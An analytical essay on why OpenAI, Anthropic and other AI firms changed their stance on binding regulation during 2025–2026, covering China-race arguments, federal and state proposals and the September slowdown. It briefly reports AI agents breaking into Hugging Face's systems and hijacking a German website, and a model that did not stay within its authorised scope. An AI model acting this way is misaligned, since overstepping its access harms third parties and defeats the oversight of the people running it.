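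An election changes many things at once, so a policy change under one president would be a better test of why companies change their positions. In 2026, the Trump administration took up pre-release reviews, an idea its own officials had once mocked, according to Platformer. A company that becomes more supportive of such reviews under Trump is not simply following a party, though it may still be following the government.

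### Rivalry with China

Abiri, a legal scholar, argues that competition with China made leniency look patriotic. He gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the resulting belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race and so protect itself. The belief is true only if a technological lead lasts, regulation slows companies significantly, and the extra speed makes the country safer on balance. Abiri rejects all three. On the second, he cites research that generally finds environmental rules have small effects on competitiveness.

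Abiri thinks the belief survives because it is convenient for companies, which want less oversight, and for politicians, who want a simple story. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy would decide a "global AI competition". The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, describes a "swift and aggressive narrative attack" that portrays regulation as hostile to innovation, and says the attack has had a chilling effect in Europe as well.

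The rivalry, unlike the election, can explain why Altman was already writing about democratic and authoritarian AI in July 2024. Opinions about the American lead also changed quickly that year. According to Obsolete, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, estimated the lead at two or three years in the spring but said by November that the United States was falling behind. Someone who believed that could sincerely have considered licensing acceptable in 2023 and dangerous in 2025. But Abiri dates the race argument to 2022, before Altman asked for licences, so the argument alone did not stop companies from asking for rules.

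OpenAI appears to have found the argument useful for other purposes. Meyer (2025) reported in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* that the company cited China against copyright limits as well as state AI laws, and Lehane told Axios that copyright was "a national security issue". The claim is not absurd, since training data affects how good a model is, but if accepted it would also save OpenAI a great deal of money.

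A company can believe that the United States is in a race with China without opposing regulation. Amodei wanted the United States to stay ahead as much as Sacks did. He thought the real threat to its lead was the sale of American chips to Chinese data centres, not a state law that applied only to the largest companies. Anthropic had stopped selling its services to Chinese-controlled companies, at some cost in revenue. Sacks predicted that China would not adopt the constraints Amodei wanted, but Kahn pointed out that China already had stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content.

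## Renewed calls for binding rules in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both asked Congress for binding rules on the most powerful models. The rules would include checks before release, an idea that Altman had called disastrous in 2025. Trump was still president, so a change of government cannot explain why the companies asked again. But his administration had started to take the danger more seriously before they asked.

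| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The White House considers reviewing models before release |
| June | Trump signs a new order on advanced AI; OpenAI and Anthropic propose federal laws |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into another company's systems; AI company employees publish a letter |
| 9 September | OpenAI calls for mandatory national rules; California enacts two laws on outside evaluation |
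| 12 September | Amodei proposes slowing the pace of development, and Altman agrees |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary accord with Trump |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading |
| 30 November | Amodei outlines a federal law; OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence |

### The White House after Mythos

That spring Anthropic gave a small number of companies a preview of Mythos, a model so good at exploiting software flaws that officials considered it a national security risk. According to Platformer, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access from about 50 companies to 120. Officials also discussed formally reviewing new models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI, the government's testing centre, early access to theirs.

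These officials had dismissed such fears a year earlier and had little to gain by admitting they were wrong, so new evidence is a good explanation for their change, though it may not be the only one. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to allow the Pentagon "all lawful use" of its models, and a public backlash against data centres was dividing Trump from his voters. But other officials were trying to get Mythos into more government agencies at the same time, which suggests that they thought it was powerful.

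By late June the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. These new controls gave companies a reason to want a law, whether or not they thought AI was dangerous. In *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) relayed a Politico report that executives at frontier companies found Trump's improvised oversight more damaging than anything Biden had proposed.

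In the worked example at the start, a firm faced no controls unless a new law passed. One firm valued the rule at 4, faced a cost of 10, and stopped asking for the rule once its support might decide the vote. If officials already impose controls that cost this firm 6, and a law would replace them, the law adds only 4 to its costs. At *q* = 0.5 the firm then gains 2 by asking, so it starts asking for regulation again even though it is no more worried than before.

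### Two proposals in June

OpenAI published its plan for a federal law the day after Trump signed his June order. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI wanted Congress to write state laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, into federal law and then preempt the states. It also wanted a stronger CAISI to evaluate frontier models and measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. In March 2025 OpenAI had offered voluntary cooperation in exchange for preemption, but it was now prepared to accept binding duties.

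Anthropic's plan was stricter. On 10 June, Amodei wrote that Trump's order should go further and require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the company's accompanying framework would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Under the framework, the government could block or delay the release of a model that posed a catastrophic risk. Anthropic (2026) also wrote in it that obeying a federal law should not protect a developer from liability under state law, and that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong law.

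OpenAI's plan would have freed it from separate state rules. Anthropic was asking for rules that could hurt it more, because its plan would have added federal duties and left the company open to lawsuits.

Mythos or the government's improvised controls could have prompted both plans, but the July break-in could not, because it came later. Anthropic also had investors to consider, having filed a draft for its share offering in early June, according to The Decoder. All of this happened within a few weeks, so the dates don't show which mattered most.

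### The incidents and the September statements

In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Anthropic and others disclosed less serious incidents in which their models had reached outside systems. Employees of AI companies also published a letter that month, and Amodei later linked to it when he introduced the phrase "pacing the frontier".

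On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Chris Lehane wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The company wanted testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and compulsory incident reports. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it also asked for evaluation gates before deployment. These requests were much closer to Altman's 2023 proposal than to his 2025 testimony, though they did not include a licence.

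OpenAI was slow to disclose its own incidents, and it was asking for a reporting duty just as journalists were revealing what it had not reported. A Reuters story in The Business Times described agents that had hijacked a German website in the spring. Company officials had known about the hijacking for weeks without making it public. A company can still sincerely want a reporting duty because voluntary reporting works badly.

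Three days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI's growing role in building new models had made progress much faster since roughly the summer, and that the Hugging Face incident could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

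He wrote that he had not asked for this before because slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful systems might go wrong. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers could now make good use of extra time, he argued.

This is the sort of statement one would expect from someone whose beliefs had changed. Amodei said when his view had changed, gave reasons that others could check, and defended his earlier position. The statement also fits reasonably well with Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause on its own, since Amodei was now asking every frontier company to slow down.

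Altman agreed within hours. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). The endorsements soon led to an antitrust lawsuit, which accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

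Amodei had already written that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. A law would bind competitors without any agreement between them, so a company has a good reason to ask for one whether it wants to slow down safely or simply wants less competition. Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would appeal to both kinds of company.

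### What the companies gave up

In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In August it had announced a shorter pause of some training. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

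These decisions slowed OpenAI down and lost it sales, so they are better evidence of what it believed than its statements are. But they mainly show that it thought its current models were hard to control. Even a company that did not fear human extinction would be careful after its agents had broken into someone else's systems, because another break-in could bring lawsuits and drive away customers.

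Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. The company wanted to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were to follow. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

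Anthropic planned to do less voluntarily than it wanted the law to require. Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic planned to try 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. The difference is reasonable because a company that waits alone loses ground to rivals, but a 14-day wait also lets Anthropic look responsible while giving up fairly little.

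Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praised the promise but said the companies had not fully kept it because they also wanted to protect their intellectual property. He doubted that compulsory audits would achieve much unless the law specified who would judge them and what would happen if a company failed.

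### The accord and the state laws

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported, but it is voluntary. Amodei welcomed it but warned that a single company could endanger the public by breaking its commitments, according to InfoCom.

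The accord resembles the promises that companies made to Biden in July 2023. Its signers included both companies whose leaders wanted binding rules and companies whose leaders did not, so signing it is weak evidence of what any of them believed.

Asking for a federal law in September again carried fairly little risk, because one seemed unlikely to pass soon. Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" meant to help China, and Congress had only a few months left before it adjourned. There was more activity than in 2023, including a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. But eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen (2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

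Supporting state laws was a bigger commitment, since states were passing them. On 9 September OpenAI backed four California bills and promised to support state legislation until Congress acted. It had objected to a patchwork of state laws since its 2024 letter against SB 1047. AFP reported in *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*, published by NDTV, that OpenAI had previously lobbied against some of the four bills.

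Newsom signed two of the four bills OpenAI praised, SB 813 and AB 1405, on the day of the company's announcement, which probably came too late to affect whether they became law. These two bills set up a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems. The other two, AB 1864 and SB 1119, dealt with screening against biological threats and protecting children from chatbots. OpenAI's promise to keep supporting state laws is stronger evidence that it favors regulation than its praise for bills the governor was about to sign, because the promise could commit it to backing bills not yet written.

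### Share offerings, elections and rivals

In late September the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain from their warnings. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought they were trying to please investors before their share offerings and prepare for a political change at the midterm elections. He said in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* that the leading companies were building "a wall or a moat" and "using the safety as the reason".

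The events of November partly test his explanation. The midterms were over and, according to UA.News, Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in its share offering. Eleven days after its shares began trading, Amodei published a more detailed plan that would let the government block a company's training runs as well as its releases. If he had spoken up only to help the share sale, he could have stopped by then. But Anthropic's share price still mattered after the sale, OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares, and protection from competitors would be valuable to both companies for years.

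David Sacks, who now co-chaired Trump's science and technology council, repeated his charge of regulatory capture. He wrote that testing and auditing were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but did not suit the many small custom models that businesses use. Anthropic's June threshold would exempt small models, and OpenAI wanted rules only for the few companies building the most powerful ones. These limits address most of Sacks's objection, but they leave out small models that someone might adapt for dangerous uses.

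Other critics worried that the companies would face too little regulation. Conrad Stosz, who once headed CAISI, the government's AI testing agency, and now works for an evaluation organisation, said the companies planned to set their own auditing terms and choose their own evaluators, and were not asking for more oversight by CAISI. This fit their September promises well, but OpenAI's June plan did ask for a stronger CAISI. In November Amodei proposed compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders.

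Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the discussion had returned to existential risk at the expense of existing dangers, such as military AI used to kill people. She was right that the companies said little about weapons. But her criticism applies less to the warnings of 2026 than to those of 2023, because Amodei and Lehane were also responding to break-ins that had already happened.

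Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who had supported SB 1047, thought the talk would "dissipate and redirect" the public's willingness to act. Some politicians wanted much more than the companies had offered. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. If companies feared a ban, it would be sensible for them to propose a moderate law to avoid it, whether or not they were worried about the danger.

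Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed to the company's recent training pause and said that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". Anthropic's answer is largely true, but many of its 2026 requests went beyond its earlier ones. OpenAI could not give the same answer because it had wanted voluntary cooperation in 2025.

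### Altman, Zuckerberg and Huang

In October Altman told Politico that he and Amodei still differed greatly. He said the world had to accept some bad things happening in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it, according to 24 Chasa, a Bulgarian newspaper. He rejected the idea that the dangers of the most powerful systems justified leaving them under the control of a few companies. He would not accept such control even in return for a guarantee against major hacking, misuse and fraud. But he did not think society should accept the worst outcomes, including a serious loss of human control.

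Altman's position was compatible with OpenAI's call for binding rules, if those rules dealt mainly with catastrophe. It also suited OpenAI's business of selling AI to a very large number of people. Anthropic replied that its proposals applied only to the most powerful models. This did not fully answer Altman, who was arguing about how many people should have access to those models.

Mark Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that the industry did not need the general slowdown others had called for, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Speaking to Trump by phone in front of a conference audience, Nvidia's Jensen Huang agreed that there had been too much alarm and said that companies could pace themselves.

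Zuckerberg and Huang both accepted that a company might choose to slow down, but saw no need for the whole industry to do so. Their interests also differed from Amodei's. Nvidia sells more chips when companies train more models, and an industry-wide slowdown would make it harder for Meta to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Both men had played down the danger well before 2026, so there's no reason to think they were hiding a new fear.

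### The proposals of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and a pace of development tied to progress on safety. He rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first. He wanted US states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and did not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

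Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how intelligent superintelligence could become relative to people, and wanted developers to prove their safeguards were adequate before passing each new capability threshold. The thresholds might be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI promised to publish its own figures. Altman admitted that limits were "not a natural position" for him.

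| Subject | OpenAI, June to November 2026 | Anthropic, June to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | Evaluation gates before deployment | The government can block or delay release |
| Further progress | Shared standards, with safeguards proven at each threshold | A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and power to block training |
| Who checks | Independent assessors and a stronger CAISI | Government agencies or licensed outsiders, and embedded evaluators |
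| State laws | Preempt them (June); support them until Congress acts (September) | Mostly leave states free to go further |

VandeHei and Allen described both companies as begging for limits. Amodei wanted Congress to act, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", while Altman and Brockman presented their limits as standards that developers should share. On the same day, Demis Hassabis endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global agreement that humans must always control AI. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation", a stronger statement than any that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had made to the Senate in 2025.

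People inside the companies seem to have been at least as worried in private as the public statements suggested. VandeHei and Allen cited earlier reporting by their colleague Madison Mills that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of that reporting. Employees who only wanted to help a share offering would probably not have told a journalist that the company's best products were too dangerous to sell.

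Changed beliefs therefore explain the statements of 2026 better than they explain OpenAI's resistance in 2025. But OpenAI's own tests had already pointed to growing danger in July 2025, a month before it asked California for a safe harbour. Altman and his colleagues may have found break-ins more convincing than an uncertain test result. The break-ins were also public, which made it much harder for OpenAI to keep opposing binding rules.
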